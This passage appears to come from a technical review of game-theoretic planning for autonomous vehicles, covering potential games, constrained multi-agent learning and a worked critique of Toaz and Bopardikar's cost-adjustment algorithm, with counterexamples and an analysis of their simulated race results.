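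In one test, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid and had to keep their expected number of collisions at or below 0.1. The turn-taking algorithm found policies that collide once in 10% of runs, but the penalty method could return policies that collide in every run. The limit is a weak safety standard because it caps only the average number of collisions, so even policies that meet it can collide.

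Rival manufacturers' cars are unlikely to take turns learning. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents a method in which all players update at once. Each player estimates the current safety cost from its own experience. If the estimate is within the limit, the player takes a small step to lower its own cost. Otherwise, it takes a small step to lower the safety cost. An extra term keeps the new policies close to the old ones, and a safety buffer below the limit absorbs small errors.

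The number of updates grows at most like 1/ε⁴ with exact gradients, and the number of samples roughly like 1/ε⁷. For independent learners without a safety limit, the best bound Jordan and colleagues cite is 1/ε^(4.5). Their guarantee requires a starting policy strictly within the limit, and room to get safer from any policy strictly within it. All players must also run the same algorithm and observe the same safety cost, because each has to know when the group is over the limit. They leave open the case where players measure safety differently. If players share one measure but have different limits, they can all adopt the strictest limit, provided they can tell one another what it is.

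### How close a Markov game is to having a potential

Few Markov games have an exact potential, so *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the earlier work on near-potential games from fixed tables to changing states. When one player alone changes its policy, its total cost and a candidate function Ψ may change by different amounts. Ψ's gap is the largest such difference over all states, players and policies, and α is the smallest gap that any function in a broad class can achieve. In every Markov game with finitely many states and actions, some function achieves α. A Markov potential game has an α of zero.

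If a joint policy minimizes the function in every state, no player can lower the function by changing its policy alone. A player's saving differs from the fall in the function by at most α, so no player can save more than α this way, and the joint policy is within α of an equilibrium. If a search gets only within ε of the minimum, a player can save at most α + ε.

This guarantee can be trivial. In the two-stage game equivalent to matching pennies, each of the four moves around the loop saves the mover 1. Any function's changes around the loop add up to zero, so it must be wrong by at least 1 on some move. A constant function is never wrong by more than 1, so α is exactly 1. The theorem then guarantees only that no player can save more than 1, which is true of every outcome.

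Estimating α is harder for a Markov game than for a fixed table, where a finite linear programme finds the closest potential. Players in a Markov game can choose from infinitely many policies, and each comparison between policies adds a constraint. Guo and colleagues therefore propose a semi-infinite linear programme, which allows infinitely many constraints, to compute an upper limit on α. For some types of game, they derive a limit by hand from a candidate function. If players have a common cost plus individual deviations from it, the limit grows with the size of the deviations. In congestion games where total road use affects the next state, the limit grows with the number of states and roads and shrinks as the number of players increases, because each player then has less influence on the traffic.

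Independent learners can also approach an approximate equilibrium in these games. Etesami (2026), in *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, studies players who see only the state and their own costs, and proves an upper bound on the average amount a player could save by deviating. If players hold their policies fixed while they collect data, the bound shrinks roughly like T^(−1/4) over T rounds of learning, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If they learn continuously, with one cost observation per step, it shrinks roughly like T^(−2/15), and halving it takes about 181 times as many.

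The saving does not shrink to zero, however, because a fixed error remains that depends on α, on any bias in the players' estimates, and on how strongly one player's action affects the next state. Etesami also removes the mismatch coefficient from the bounds, which matters for vehicles because the positions and speeds of several cars can combine into a vast number of states.

### Choosing a potential for training

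α-RACER, a car-racing planner by Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry, uses an approximate potential called a near-potential function, which it learns in advance from simulated races. During a race, it looks for the joint strategy with the best value of that function. This search is faster than repeatedly solving each car's problem separately until the answers agree.

Learning a function that fits every possible policy is difficult and partly wasted effort, since the players will use only a few of them. Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *NePPO*, require a good fit only near the equilibrium that the function itself produces. They take a candidate function Φ and find a joint policy that is an equilibrium when every player has Φ as its cost. They then let each player i switch alone to the policy that is best for its real cost. Restated in costs, their error measure is

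Fᵢ(Φ) = (player i's saving from the switch) + (the rise in Φ caused by the switch).

Neither term can be negative, so if Fᵢ is at most α for every player, no player can save more than α by deviating. The training method adjusts Φ to make the largest Fᵢ small.

This condition is much easier to satisfy than having an exact potential. The two water companies' adjusted game has no exact potential, but it has a strict equilibrium in which both companies stay clean. If Φ is lowest at that equilibrium, neither company wants to switch, and F is zero for both.

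The choice of Φ can also select an equilibrium. In the stag hunt with the 2022 costs, the exact potential is lowest when both hunt hare. If Φ is instead the hunters' total cost, it is lowest when both hunt stag. F is zero for both functions, so minimizing it does not favor the better equilibrium. To favor that equilibrium, the designer has to limit which functions the algorithm may consider. Kalanther and colleagues describe this choice as a way to influence the quality of the equilibrium.

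The method cannot make a good outcome stable if that outcome isn't stable already. In the careful/fast game, the total cost is lowest at careful/careful, but either driver could then save 1 by speeding up, which would raise the total by 1. F is therefore 2 when the total cost is used as the potential. The exact potential has an F of zero, so training would select it instead and lead to fast/fast.

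The algorithm gives all agents a common per-step reward, trains them with an existing method for cooperative agents, and separately trains each agent's best response. It then tries small changes to the reward function and keeps adjusting it in the direction that lowers F. In Kalanther and colleagues' experiments, the algorithm worked better than three standard methods, MAPPO, IPPO and MADDPG. The guarantee assumes that both kinds of training succeed. If an agent fails to find its best response, the measured F can be too low, which makes the result look more stable than it is.

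### Taking over from an automated driver

Players can face a choice between equilibria even when they have identical costs. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025) models a human and an automated system that share control of one vehicle. The state includes which of them is driving. At each step, each can stay idle or act to transfer control, and acting has a cost. While the human is driving, the system can take over only if the human requests it and the system acts at the same time. While the system is driving, the human can sometimes take over without its agreement.

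Suppose the human is driving. Let v_H be the expected future cost if the human continues and v_A the cost if the system takes over. The human pays h to make a request and the system pays a to act. Their common cost is:

| | System idle | System takes over |
|---|---|---|
| **Human idle** | v_H | v_H + a |
| **Human requests** | v_H + h | v_A + h + a |

A common cost is its own potential, so a pure equilibrium exists. Under Banik and Hovakimyan's rule, control transfers when v_A + h + a is no greater than v_H, and otherwise the human stays in charge. They describe this equilibrium as unique, which is too strong, because staying idle is always an equilibrium, however dangerous it is for the human to continue. If only one of the two acts, a request adds h or a takeover attempt adds a, and control does not transfer.

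For example, let v_H be 10, v_A be 4, and h and a each be 1. A transfer lowers the common cost from 10 to 6, but either party acting alone would raise it to 11. A computer that plans for both can choose the transfer, but a real driver has to expect the system to respond, and the system has to expect the request.

Banik and Hovakimyan also construct a potential game for cases in which the human's and the system's objectives differ somewhat, and apply their approach to a vehicle following a path with straight and curved sections.

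## 2025: an algorithm that adjusts one agent's costs

Toaz and Bopardikar model a car race as a series of separate games. In each game, two cars choose from a few trajectories, and neither knows for certain what the other will do. Their 2025 algorithm changes one car's cost table, leaving the other's unchanged, so that the game has an exact potential. The pair of trajectories that minimizes this potential trades off progress against safety without going to either extreme.

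### The two players

Each player has two costs. The competitive cost A rewards progress at the other player's expense, so it is zero-sum (A₂ = −A₁). The safety cost B has an exact potential, as when both players bear the same cost for a collision. Player 2 combines its costs in a weighted sum, C₂ = θ₁A₂ + θ₂B₂, and plays its security action in the resulting cost table. Player 1 knows the weights, so it can work out this action, column c, before choosing its own.

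Player 1 uses its costs to shortlist actions rather than adding them together. Given column c, an action makes the list if it is individually undominated and is not the worst action on either cost. (Toaz and Bopardikar's formula for the first condition requires an action to be best on both costs, but their worked example shows that they mean undominated.) Player 1 then sets its safety costs aside, adds a table of corrections E to A₁, and plays its security action in the resulting table.

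### The optimization

For each action r on the shortlist, a computer looks for the smallest E that gives the tables A₁ + E and C₂ an exact potential φ with its lowest point at row r and column c. It minimizes the sum of all E(i, j)², with φ(r, c) = 0, under three conditions:

1. [A₁ + E](i, j) − [A₁ + E](i′, j) = φ(i, j) − φ(i′, j) for all rows i and i′ and every column j
2. C₂(i, j) − C₂(i, j′) = φ(i, j) − φ(i, j′) for every row i and all columns j and j′
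3. φ(i, j) > 0 for every cell except (r, c)

The sum is the squared size of the adjustment. Conditions 1 and 2, one for each player's moves, make φ an exact potential. Condition 2 contains no correction because player 1 cannot change player 2's costs. Condition 3 puts the minimum of φ at the chosen cell, which makes that cell a pure equilibrium.

*Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations* (2016) had already used the equations in conditions 1 and 2 to restrict a search to games with an exact potential. Because the conditions are linear and the objective is a sum of squares, a computer can reliably find the smallest E. Toaz and Bopardikar replace the strict inequality in condition 3 with a requirement that the other cells be at least ε, which is less than a millionth. In their measurements, the running time grew roughly with the cube of the number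 of actions, which is fast enough for small tables.

The conditions leave the computer less freedom than they seem to. By condition 2, φ equals C₂ plus a constant for each row. By condition 1, A₁ + E equals φ plus a constant for each column. Therefore

A₁(i, j) + E(i, j) = C₂(i, j) + kᵢ + hⱼ.

Player 1's adjusted costs are player 2's costs plus a constant kᵢ for each of player 1's actions and a constant hⱼ for each of player 2's. The algorithm chooses only these constants. The hⱼ are nonstrategic, meaning they don't change how player 1's actions compare with each other, so of these constants, only the kᵢ affect which row contains the potential's lowest point.

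### Ranking the shortlist

The algorithm solves this problem for every action on the shortlist and keeps the solution with the smallest E. Pareto optimality cannot rank undominated actions, and Toaz and Bopardikar suggest ranking them by the size of E. They compare this size to the control effort needed to force the outcome into a desired set.

This ranking can favor poor trade-offs, because E measures changes to competitive costs only. Suppose player 1 has four options against column c, with (competitive, safety) costs of (0, 10), (1, 9), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and neither player's choice affects how the other's options compare. The shortlist contains the two middle options. To give (1, 9) the lowest competitive cost, the computer moves the 0 and the 1 to 0.5, a change of size 0.71 in each column. To give (2, 1) the lowest, it moves the 0 and the 2 to 1, a change of size 1.41. The algorithm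 therefore picks (1, 9), although (2, 1) has a safety cost eight units lower and a competitive cost only one unit higher.

If no action on the shortlist has a solution, player 1 falls back on its security action for the weighted sum θ₁A₁ + θ₂B₁. This happened in about half of all decisions in Toaz and Bopardikar's simulated races. One cause is an empty shortlist, which occurs when all of a car's trajectories are equally safe and so tie for the worst safety cost.

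*Vector Cost Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems with Contemporary Validation Strategies* (Toaz, Goss and colleagues, 2025) extends the algorithm to any number of costs. E still adjusts only the first cost, so only the shortlist changes. Fewer decisions had a solution with three costs than with two, but there were more candidates to choose from.

### What player 2's costs allow

For some cells, no adjustment can make φ lowest there, however large E is. Within row r, φ differs from C₂ only by a constant, so φ is lowest at column c only if C₂ is lowest there too. The computer can raise φ in every other row i by increasing that row's constant kᵢ. A solution therefore exists exactly when column c is player 2's strict best reply to row r.

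This is Toaz and Bopardikar's Theorem 2, though their notation obscures it. The theorem's inequalities fit the matrix in its proof, but under the definition of row differences printed before the theorem, they would require column c to be player 2's worst reply. Checking a simple majority of the entries in a row, as Toaz and Bopardikar also suggest, is not enough, because a single column with a lower cost moves the row's minimum. With nine actions, column c must have a lower cost than each of the other eight columns.

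The condition can fail because player 2 plays a security action, which is not always a best reply. In the careful/fast game with a weight of 3 on risk, player 2's security action is careful, but careful is its best reply only when player 1 plays fast. So no change to player 1's costs can give that game an exact potential with its lowest point at careful/careful.

In a purely competitive game, player 2's best reply to a row is the column with the highest cost for player 1. Player 1 can therefore choose a cell only if it has the highest cost for player 1 in its row. A shared safety cost loosens this restriction because player 2 also wants to avoid collisions.

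### Three trajectories each

Toaz and Bopardikar illustrate the algorithm with two vehicles that have three trajectories each. If player 1 chooses action i and player 2 chooses action j, player 1's competitive cost is j − i and both players have a safety cost of i + j − 2. Higher-numbered actions are more aggressive. Player 1's costs are:

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 | Player 2: action 3 |
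|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: action 1** | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1: action 2** | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Player 1: action 3** | (−2, 2) | (−1, 3) | (0, 4) |

With a weight of 2 on competition and 1 on safety, player 1's weighted cost is 3j − i − 2 and player 2's is 3i − j − 2. When either player raises their action by one, their own weighted cost falls by 1 and the other player's rises by 3, so action 3 is strictly dominant for both. It is also each player's security action. Both choose it, and each has a competition cost of 0 and a safety cost of 4, the highest safety cost in the table.

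When player 2 plays action 3, player 1's three actions have costs (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 4). Action 1 has the highest competition cost and action 3 has the highest safety cost, so only action 2 stays on the shortlist. Player 2's strict best reply to action 2 is action 3, so Theorem 2 allows the cell (2, 3). The computer finds the following corrections, which are the same in all three columns.

| Player 1's action | A₁ against action 3 | E | A₁ + E | φ |
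|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **2** | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε | ε |

Six entries change by 0.5, so the adjustment size is √1.5, or about 1.22. Action 2 is now player 1's security action and its best reply to action 3, by a margin of only ε. Play moves from (3, 3) to (2, 3), where player 1's costs are (1, 3) and player 2's are (−1, 3). Player 1 does one unit worse on competitive cost and one unit better on safety, while player 2 does one unit better on both.

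### Why weights cannot select action 2

Player 1's three options against action 3 lie on a straight line because their two costs always add up to 4, so the middle option's weighted sum is the average of the other two. Action 1 has the lowest sum if safety has the greater weight, and action 3 has the lowest if competition does. All three tie when the weights are equal, so no weights can make a player prefer action 2 to both alternatives. Toaz and Bopardikar state that no weights produce an equilibrium at (2, 2), but equal weights make all nine cells equilibria, because neither player's choice then affects its own weighted cost.

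A weighted maximum, which counts only the largest weighted cost, can reach compromises that a weighted sum misses. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, give the example of a robot that needs a short path past two obstacles without getting too close to either. Many of the best compromises run between the obstacles, where a weighted sum misses them. The weighted maximum can reach them all with the same number of weights.

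In the game with three trajectories, weighting competition by 3 and safety by 1 gives player 1's three actions weighted maxima of 6, 3 and 4 against action 3. Action 2 has the lowest value, so it is the best response without any change to the costs. Each of these values is also the worst in its row, so action 2 is the security action too. A weighted sum with the same weights gives 8, 6 and 4, which selects action 3 instead.

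Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, prove a limit on this loss from using a weighted sum. With n costs, the option that the sum selects has a weighted maximum at most n times the lowest available. Here the ratio is 4 to 3, and the limit is 2. Using the weighted maximum instead makes finding the best route through a large network NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but this doesn't matter for a car that compares nine trajectories.

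### A smaller change

The game with three trajectories already has an exact potential, so the adjustment only moves the potential's lowest point. Both the weighted game and the pair of tables A₁ and C₂ that the algorithm starts from have the potential −i − j, which is lowest at (3, 3). The zero-sum cost j − i is compatible with a potential game because it splits into a row term and a column term, although *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (2024) describes zero-sum costs as incompatible with potential games.

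A designer can get the same result by changing only the third column of A₁, lowering the 1 to 0.5 and raising the 0 to just over 0.5. Action 3 still strictly dominates for player 2, and player 1's best reply to it is now action 2, so (2, 3) is the only equilibrium. Action 2 is also player 1's security action. The adjustment size is √0.5, or about 0.71, and no smaller adjustment works because it has to close a gap of 1 between two entries. Wu and colleagues likewise install equilibria in zero-sum games without requiring a potential.

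The original adjustment is larger because it requires an exact potential. Player 2 saves the same amount by switching columns whichever row player 1 chooses, so an exact potential requires player 1's savings from switching rows to be the same in every column. The computer must then repeat the third column's correction in the other two, which makes the adjustment √3 times as large, or three times as large if there were nine columns.

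The lower-cost version has no exact potential, because the four-cycle sum for the last two rows and columns is about −1 instead of zero. But improvement paths still end, since player 2 only moves to higher-numbered actions and player 1 cannot cycle by itself.

Toaz and Bopardikar state the problem as finding the smallest E that makes a shortlisted action player 1's unique security action. This does not require a potential, so by that standard the smaller change is the right answer, not theirs. Player 1 could also simply choose action 2, since it knows player 2's action and has only one candidate. When the shortlist is longer, the size of E matters only for ranking the candidates.

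### What an exact potential could add

In many games, the competitive cost does not split. Suppose an attacker and a defender play matching pennies, each choosing left or right. The attacker's cost is 1 if they choose the same side and −1 if they don't, and safety is the same for every pair of choices. The algorithm's shortlist would be empty, but one can still solve the optimization for left/left.

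The attacker's adjusted costs must then equal the defender's costs plus constants, so an attacker who wanted to avoid the defender now wants to meet it. All four entries change by 2, for an adjustment size of 4. The new game has an exact potential, but right/right is an equilibrium as well as left/left. A designer could instead change only the two entries in the left column, moving both to about 0, for an adjustment size of about 1.41. Left then strictly dominates right for the attacker, and left/left is the only equilibrium.

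Copying player 2's costs makes more sense when the competition does split. In the follow-up by Toaz and colleagues, the competitive cost is the difference between the cars' angles around a circular track, which splits if each car's angle depends only on its own trajectory. The cars then affect each other's choices only through the cost of coming too close. Because the algorithm requires an exact potential, it includes that cost in player 1's competitive table with player 2's weight, whereas a weighted sum would use player 1's own weight.

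An exact potential would be more useful if the players had to find the equilibrium themselves. Players who took turns switching to actions that were better for them would reach an equilibrium, and log-linear learning with little noise would let the designer choose which equilibrium they reached.

A potential also helps when there are too many joint plans to list, as in Liu and Liu's simulated intersection. *Strategically Robust Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization* (2026) extends this approach to vehicles that guard against errors in their predictions of one another. If the cost between two vehicles depends only on their distance and all vehicles are equally cautious, the game keeps its exact potential, and any joint plan that minimizes the potential is an equilibrium among the cautious vehicles.

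Toaz and Bopardikar's players use none of these advantages. Player 2 calculates a security action from its own table and never responds to player 1's adjusted costs, and player 1 knows player 2's action in advance. Each player has nine trajectories, so ensuring that player 1's best reply to a known column is a particular row takes eight inequalities, while an exact potential requires 64 equalities.

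### If both players adjust

Toaz and Bopardikar briefly consider a game in which both players adjust their costs. Theorem 2's restriction then no longer applies, because corrections to player 2's cost table can make any column player 2's best reply. The designer can put the potential's minimum at any cell, a result they compare to central planning.

They do not explain how two independent players would agree on a cell. Each player's shortlist depends on the other's final action, so neither can draw up its list first. This is not a problem in the game with three trajectories, because action 2 is each player's only candidate whatever the other does. Both would choose it, which Toaz and Bopardikar consider the logical outcome, and each would have costs of (0, 2). If both chose action 1, each would have costs of (0, 0), but action 1 is never shortlisted because it has the highest competitive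 cost against any fixed action of the opponent.

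## 2025: the algorithm's guarantees, checked by hand and in simulated races

Toaz and Bopardikar claim four guarantees for the actions their algorithm selects: player 1's action is Pareto optimal on its original costs, it avoids worst-case outcomes, the two players' actions form a unique pure equilibrium, and both are security actions. These guarantees can't apply when the algorithm finds no solution and player 1 falls back on a weighted sum. Small examples show that even when the algorithm finds a solution, some of the guarantees can fail and others are weaker than they seem.

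### Pareto optimal against one action

"Pareto optimal" here means individually undominated. The printed definition is stricter and requires an action to be best on both costs, which would leave the shortlist empty in the three-trajectory example. When player 2 plays action 3, player 1's action 3 is best on competition and its action 1 is best on safety. If an action were best on both costs, it would be the best reply under any positive weights, and nobody would need to adjust the costs.

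The same example shows that this property implies little about the two cars as a pair. The table lists each player's costs as (competition, safety), then the weighted costs of players 1 and 2, with competition weighted 2 and safety weighted 1.

| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Player 1's costs | Player 2's costs | Weighted costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 and 3 (before the adjustment)** | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 4, 4 |
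| **2 and 3 (after the adjustment)** | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | 5, 1 |
| **1 and 2** | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 3, −1 |
| **1 and 1** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0, 0 |

The adjustment raises player 1's weighted cost from 4 to 5 and lowers player 2's from 4 to 1. If both played action 1, each would have a weighted cost of 0. That outcome is not better for player 2 on every separate cost, because player 2 would lose its lead. But the outcome (1, 2) keeps the same gap between the cars as the algorithm's outcome, (2, 3), and lowers the safety cost from 3 to 1 for both. The algorithm's outcome is therefore not jointly Pareto optimal, whether the costs are added up or kept separate. Player 1 can't reach either better outcome alone, because action 3 is dominant for player 2.

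The worst-case guarantee excludes only the worst action on each cost, so with nine trajectories the second worst may still qualify. The guarantee also holds only if player 2 takes the action that player 1 expects. Otherwise, the selected action may be the worst one available.

### A counterexample to Theorem 1

In Theorem 1, Toaz and Bopardikar state that the two selected actions are security actions in the adjusted game and form an equilibrium. The following game meets all their assumptions. Competition is zero-sum, both players have the same safety cost, and both weights are 1.

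| | Player 1's costs (competition, safety) | Player 2's weighted cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1, column 1** | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 1, column 2** | (7, 13) | 6 | 6 |
| **Row 2, column 1** | (5, 9) | 4 | 5 |
| **Row 2, column 2** | (2, 2) | 0 | 1 |

Player 2's worst cost is 4 in column 1 and 6 in column 2, so its security action is column 1. Against column 1, row 1 is better for player 1 on both costs, so row 1 is the only action on the shortlist. Player 1's competitive costs and player 2's weighted costs already have an exact potential whose only minimum is at row 1, column 1, so the smallest adjustment is zero.

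In its last step, the algorithm picks player 1's security action in the adjusted competitive table. Row 1 can give a cost of 7 and row 2 at most 5, so it picks row 2. Play ends at row 2, column 1, where player 1 has costs of (5, 9), both the highest it can get against column 1. This is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could lower its competitive cost by 5 by switching rows, and player 2 could lower its weighted cost by 4 by switching columns.

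The theorem's proof starts from the fact that equilibria and security actions generally differ in games with two cost tables. It then shows that the potential's lowest point is an equilibrium, but assumes without proof that player 1's security action lies in the row containing that point.

An exact potential does not guarantee this. An equilibrium depends only on comparisons within a column, while a security action also depends on comparisons between columns. Adding 3 to player 1's competitive costs in column 1 does not change its incentives, but it raises the worst cost of row 2 to 8 and leaves that of row 1 at 7, so row 1 becomes the security action.

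Security strategies and equilibrium strategies coincide in two-player zero-sum games where the players may randomise, but not in general. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) start from any equilibrium of a two-player game and construct another game with the same incentives. In the new game, that equilibrium keeps its payoffs and every security strategy guarantees at least those payoffs. A designer who knows only the players' incentives therefore can't tell how well security play will do compared with equilibrium play.

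### Repairing the last step

The fault is easy to repair. Player 1 already knows which column player 2 will choose, so it can pick the row with the lowest adjusted cost in that column. This is always the intended row, because the potential is lowest at the target cell. One phrase in the proof ties player 1's action to player 2's column, which suggests that Toaz and Bopardikar may have meant player 1 to choose this way, but the algorithm as printed minimizes the worst cost over all columns.

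This repair no longer guarantees that player 1 plays a security action. To keep that guarantee too, the computer could lower the 7 to just under 6 and raise the 5 to just over 6. The game would still have an exact potential with the same lowest point, but the adjustment size would be about 1.41 instead of zero.

Row 1 is the better choice only if player 1 predicts player 2 well. Against column 2, it has costs of (7, 13), the highest in the table. With equal weights on both costs, row 1 has the lower expected cost as long as the chance of column 2 is below 47%. A cautious designer might prefer row 2 to avoid the risk of those high costs, but then the result is not an equilibrium.

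In their follow-up paper, Toaz and colleagues restate Theorem 1 but acknowledge that player 1's security action may not match the row of the potential's minimum. They write that the algorithm filters out such solutions in practice. In this game the filter doesn't help, because it removes the only candidate and player 1 falls back on its security action for the weighted sum. That action is row 2 again, since its worst weighted cost is 14, compared with 20 for row 1.

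### More than one equilibrium

The game has a second equilibrium at row 2, column 2, where either player would lose by switching alone. As in the left/right game, a single lowest point of the potential doesn't rule out other equilibria. In the example with three trajectories, the equilibrium is unique only because action 3 is dominant for player 2.

A designer can make the equilibrium unique with a larger adjustment. To remove the second equilibrium, player 1 must also prefer row 1 against column 2, which means closing the gap of 5 between the 7 and the 2. Moving both to about 4.5 makes row 1 both dominant and the security action, with an adjustment size of 3.54. If the game must keep its exact potential, the designer has to repeat the correction in column 1, which raises the size to 5.

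Toaz and Bopardikar sometimes make the weaker claim that the equilibrium is the only *admissible* one, meaning that no other equilibrium is at least as good for both players and better for one. That claim holds here because player 2's weighted cost is 0 at both equilibria, while player 1's competitive cost is 0 at the first and 2 at the second.

It doesn't hold in general, as the stag hunt shows. Let player 1's competitive costs be its stag hunt costs. Let the shared safety cost be 0 if both hunt stag, 5 if only one does and 4 if neither does. With equal weights, player 2's weighted costs are then its own stag hunt costs. Its security action is hare, and player 1's only candidate against hare is also hare. The potential is already lowest at hare/hare, so the algorithm changes nothing and both hunt hare. In the game the algorithm works with, each player has a cost of 2 at hare/hare but 0 at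 stag/stag, which is also an equilibrium. The safety cost is also lower at stag/stag.

### A margin of one millionth

In the three-trajectory example, the adjusted equilibrium has a margin of only ε, so it is guaranteed to remain an equilibrium only if errors in the costs are smaller than half a millionth.

A designer can ask for a larger margin d by replacing ε with d in the optimization. The adjusted cost of action 2 must then be lower than that of action 3 by d, although it starts out higher by 1. The cheapest way to do this is to lower the three entries for action 2 by (1 + d)/2 and raise the three for action 3 by the same amount. Six entries change, so

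adjustment size = √1.5 × (1 + d).

This holds for d up to 1. Player 2's cost rises by exactly 1 when it switches from action 3 to action 2, and the algorithm can't change player 2's costs, so no adjustment gives the equilibrium a margin above 1. A margin of 0.5 needs an adjustment of size 1.84 and tolerates errors below 0.25. The largest margin, 1, needs an adjustment of size 2.45, twice the original, and tolerates errors below 0.5.

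How much this matters depends on how the car uses its adjusted costs. Toaz and Bopardikar's car calculates E from the same table it then acts on, so a wrong entry in that table doesn't by itself reverse its choice, though rounding between the two steps could. The prediction of player 2's action is less sensitive to errors. Player 2's three actions have worst costs of 6, 5 and 4, so player 1 still predicts action 3 if its estimates of these costs are each off by less than 0.5.

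The thin margin would matter more if a designer gave the adjusted costs to cars that learn by trial and error. Under log-linear learning with a noise level of 0.1, the cars would spend about half their time at (2, 3) and half at (3, 3), the outcome that the adjustment was meant to replace, because the potential differs by only ε between the two.

### What player 1 gives up

Toaz and Bopardikar also state a bound on player 1's loss of competitive performance. Against player 2's chosen column, the selected action's competitive cost exceeds that of the security action for competition alone by at most the adjustment size. The bound holds in the three-trajectory example, where the loss is 1 and the adjustment size is 1.22.

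In general, the loss is at most √2 times the size of the adjustment E. Suppose that in player 2's column the selected action originally costs g more than some other action. E must close that gap, and the smallest way to do so is to lower the selected action's cost by g/2 and raise the other's by g/2. These two changes alone have size g/√2, so the size of E is at least g/√2.

A two-by-two game reaches this limit. Player 1's competitive cost is 1 at row 1, column 1, and 0 in the other three cells. Player 2's weighted cost is 0 in column 1 and 1 in column 2. To put the potential's lowest point at row 1, column 1, the computer lowers player 1's cost there from 1 to 0.5 and raises the cost in the cell below from 0 to just over 0.5. The adjustment size is about 0.71, but player 1's original cost is 1 higher than it would be in row 2.

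### One hundred races

The algorithm could still work well in races without all its guarantees. Toaz and Bopardikar tested it in simulated races in which an attacker with a 50% higher top speed tries to pass a defender. Each car has nine possible trajectories, which combine speeding up, slowing down or holding speed with turning left, turning right or going straight. Each trajectory point off the track adds a small penalty to the safety cost, and crossing the other car's trajectory adds a large one.

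They ran 100 races in each of three set-ups, with the same sequence of starting positions. In the first, both cars used weighted sums. In the other two, one car used the algorithm, either as attacker or as defender. The optimization found a solution in 49.15% of decisions.

| | Both use weighted sums | Adjusting car attacks | Adjusting car defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | 38 | 27 | 31 |
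| **Collisions** | 55 | 21 | 47 |
| **Attacker off track** | 11 | 39 | 33 |
| **Collisions plus off track** | 66 | 60 | 80 |
| **Attacker's time in the lead** | 64% | 58% | 62% |
| **Attacker's average laps** | 1.61 | 1.51 | 1.55 |
| **Defender's average laps** | 0.88 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

Toaz and Bopardikar emphasize that collisions fall by 62% when the adjusting car attacks. They call the loss in performance small, citing the six-point drop in time in the lead and the loss of 0.1 laps. But passes fall by 29%, and the attacker leaves the track three and a half times as often. The total number of collisions and off-track events falls only from 66 to 60. These figures count events, and some races had more than one, since passes, collisions and off-track events add up to 104 in 100 races with two weighted-sum cars.

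With 100 independent races per set-up, chance alone would almost never reduce collisions from 55 to 21 or raise off-track events from 11 to 39. Chance could plausibly explain the drop in passes from 38 to 27, and could easily explain the smaller drop in collisions, from 55 to 47, when the adjusting car defends.

Whether the races became safer depends on how bad a collision is compared with leaving the track. When the car using the algorithm attacks, there are 34 fewer collisions and 28 more off-track events, which is an improvement if a collision is at least as bad as leaving the track. When it defends, there are 8 fewer collisions but the attacker leaves the track 22 more times, which is an improvement only if a collision is more than 2.75 times as bad. The attacker in these races is the weighted-sum car, which Toaz and Bopardikar say reacted poorly to some of the defender's choices. The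 car using the algorithm therefore defended its position better, but partly because the attacker left the track more often.

Toaz and Bopardikar explain that many of the adjusting attacker's off-track events happened during a pass, when it had to choose between hitting the other car and leaving the track. They had deliberately set a lower penalty for leaving the track than for a collision, so they don't consider this behavior entirely undesirable.

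### What the races compare

The weighted-sum car is a weak baseline. Toaz and Bopardikar tuned its weights by hand until it consistently stayed on the track and avoided collisions whenever possible. Yet two such cars collided 55 times in 100 races, and they acknowledge that the weights tended to favor competition over safety. A higher weight on safety might also have prevented many collisions.

The adjusting car also has the advantage, separate from the cost adjustment, of knowing which trajectory the other car will choose, while a weighted-sum car guards against the worst of all nine. In the counterexample to Theorem 1, a weighted-sum player who knew that player 2 would choose column 1 would choose row 1, and both players would have costs of zero. Toaz and Bopardikar don't report races with a weighted-sum car that has this knowledge, so we can't tell from the results how much of the drop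 in collisions comes from the adjustment and how much from the prediction.

The optimization's low success rate is less of a problem than it sounds because the algorithm was most active in the decisions that mattered for safety. Toaz and colleagues report that the version with two costs operated only when a trajectory was projected to cross the track's edge or the other car's path.

### A third cost

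With two costs, collisions and trips off the track count towards the same total, so they can't be told apart in the shortlist. Toaz and Bopardikar proposed giving each its own cost, which they thought would probably reduce the trips off the track.

Toaz and colleagues tried this in the follow-up, with separate costs for progress, track boundaries and closeness to the other car. At first, the algorithm fell back on weighted sums "virtually every time". The computer could find tables with an exact potential whose lowest point was in the right place, but the filter rejected them because player 1's security action was in a different row. Toaz and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes in the cost functions. But the rejections also reflect the gap in Theorem 1, and choosing the best row within player 2's column would have avoided them.

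Instead, the researchers reshaped the costs so that the boundary cost, previously zero everywhere on the track, rose smoothly from the centre line, and the closeness cost fell smoothly with distance. They then ran 500 races with each method, using four starting arrangements and 125 combinations of weights for the attacker.

| | Weighted sum | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes** | 318 | 448 |
| **Off track** | 120 | 50 |
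| **Collisions** | 0 | 0 |
| **Average closest distance** | 2.6 m | 3.9 m |
| **Average closeness cost** | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Here the algorithm led to more passes and fewer trips off the track, so the earlier trade-off between passing and staying on the track disappeared. The adjusting car also kept a greater minimum distance on average, though its average closeness cost was slightly higher.

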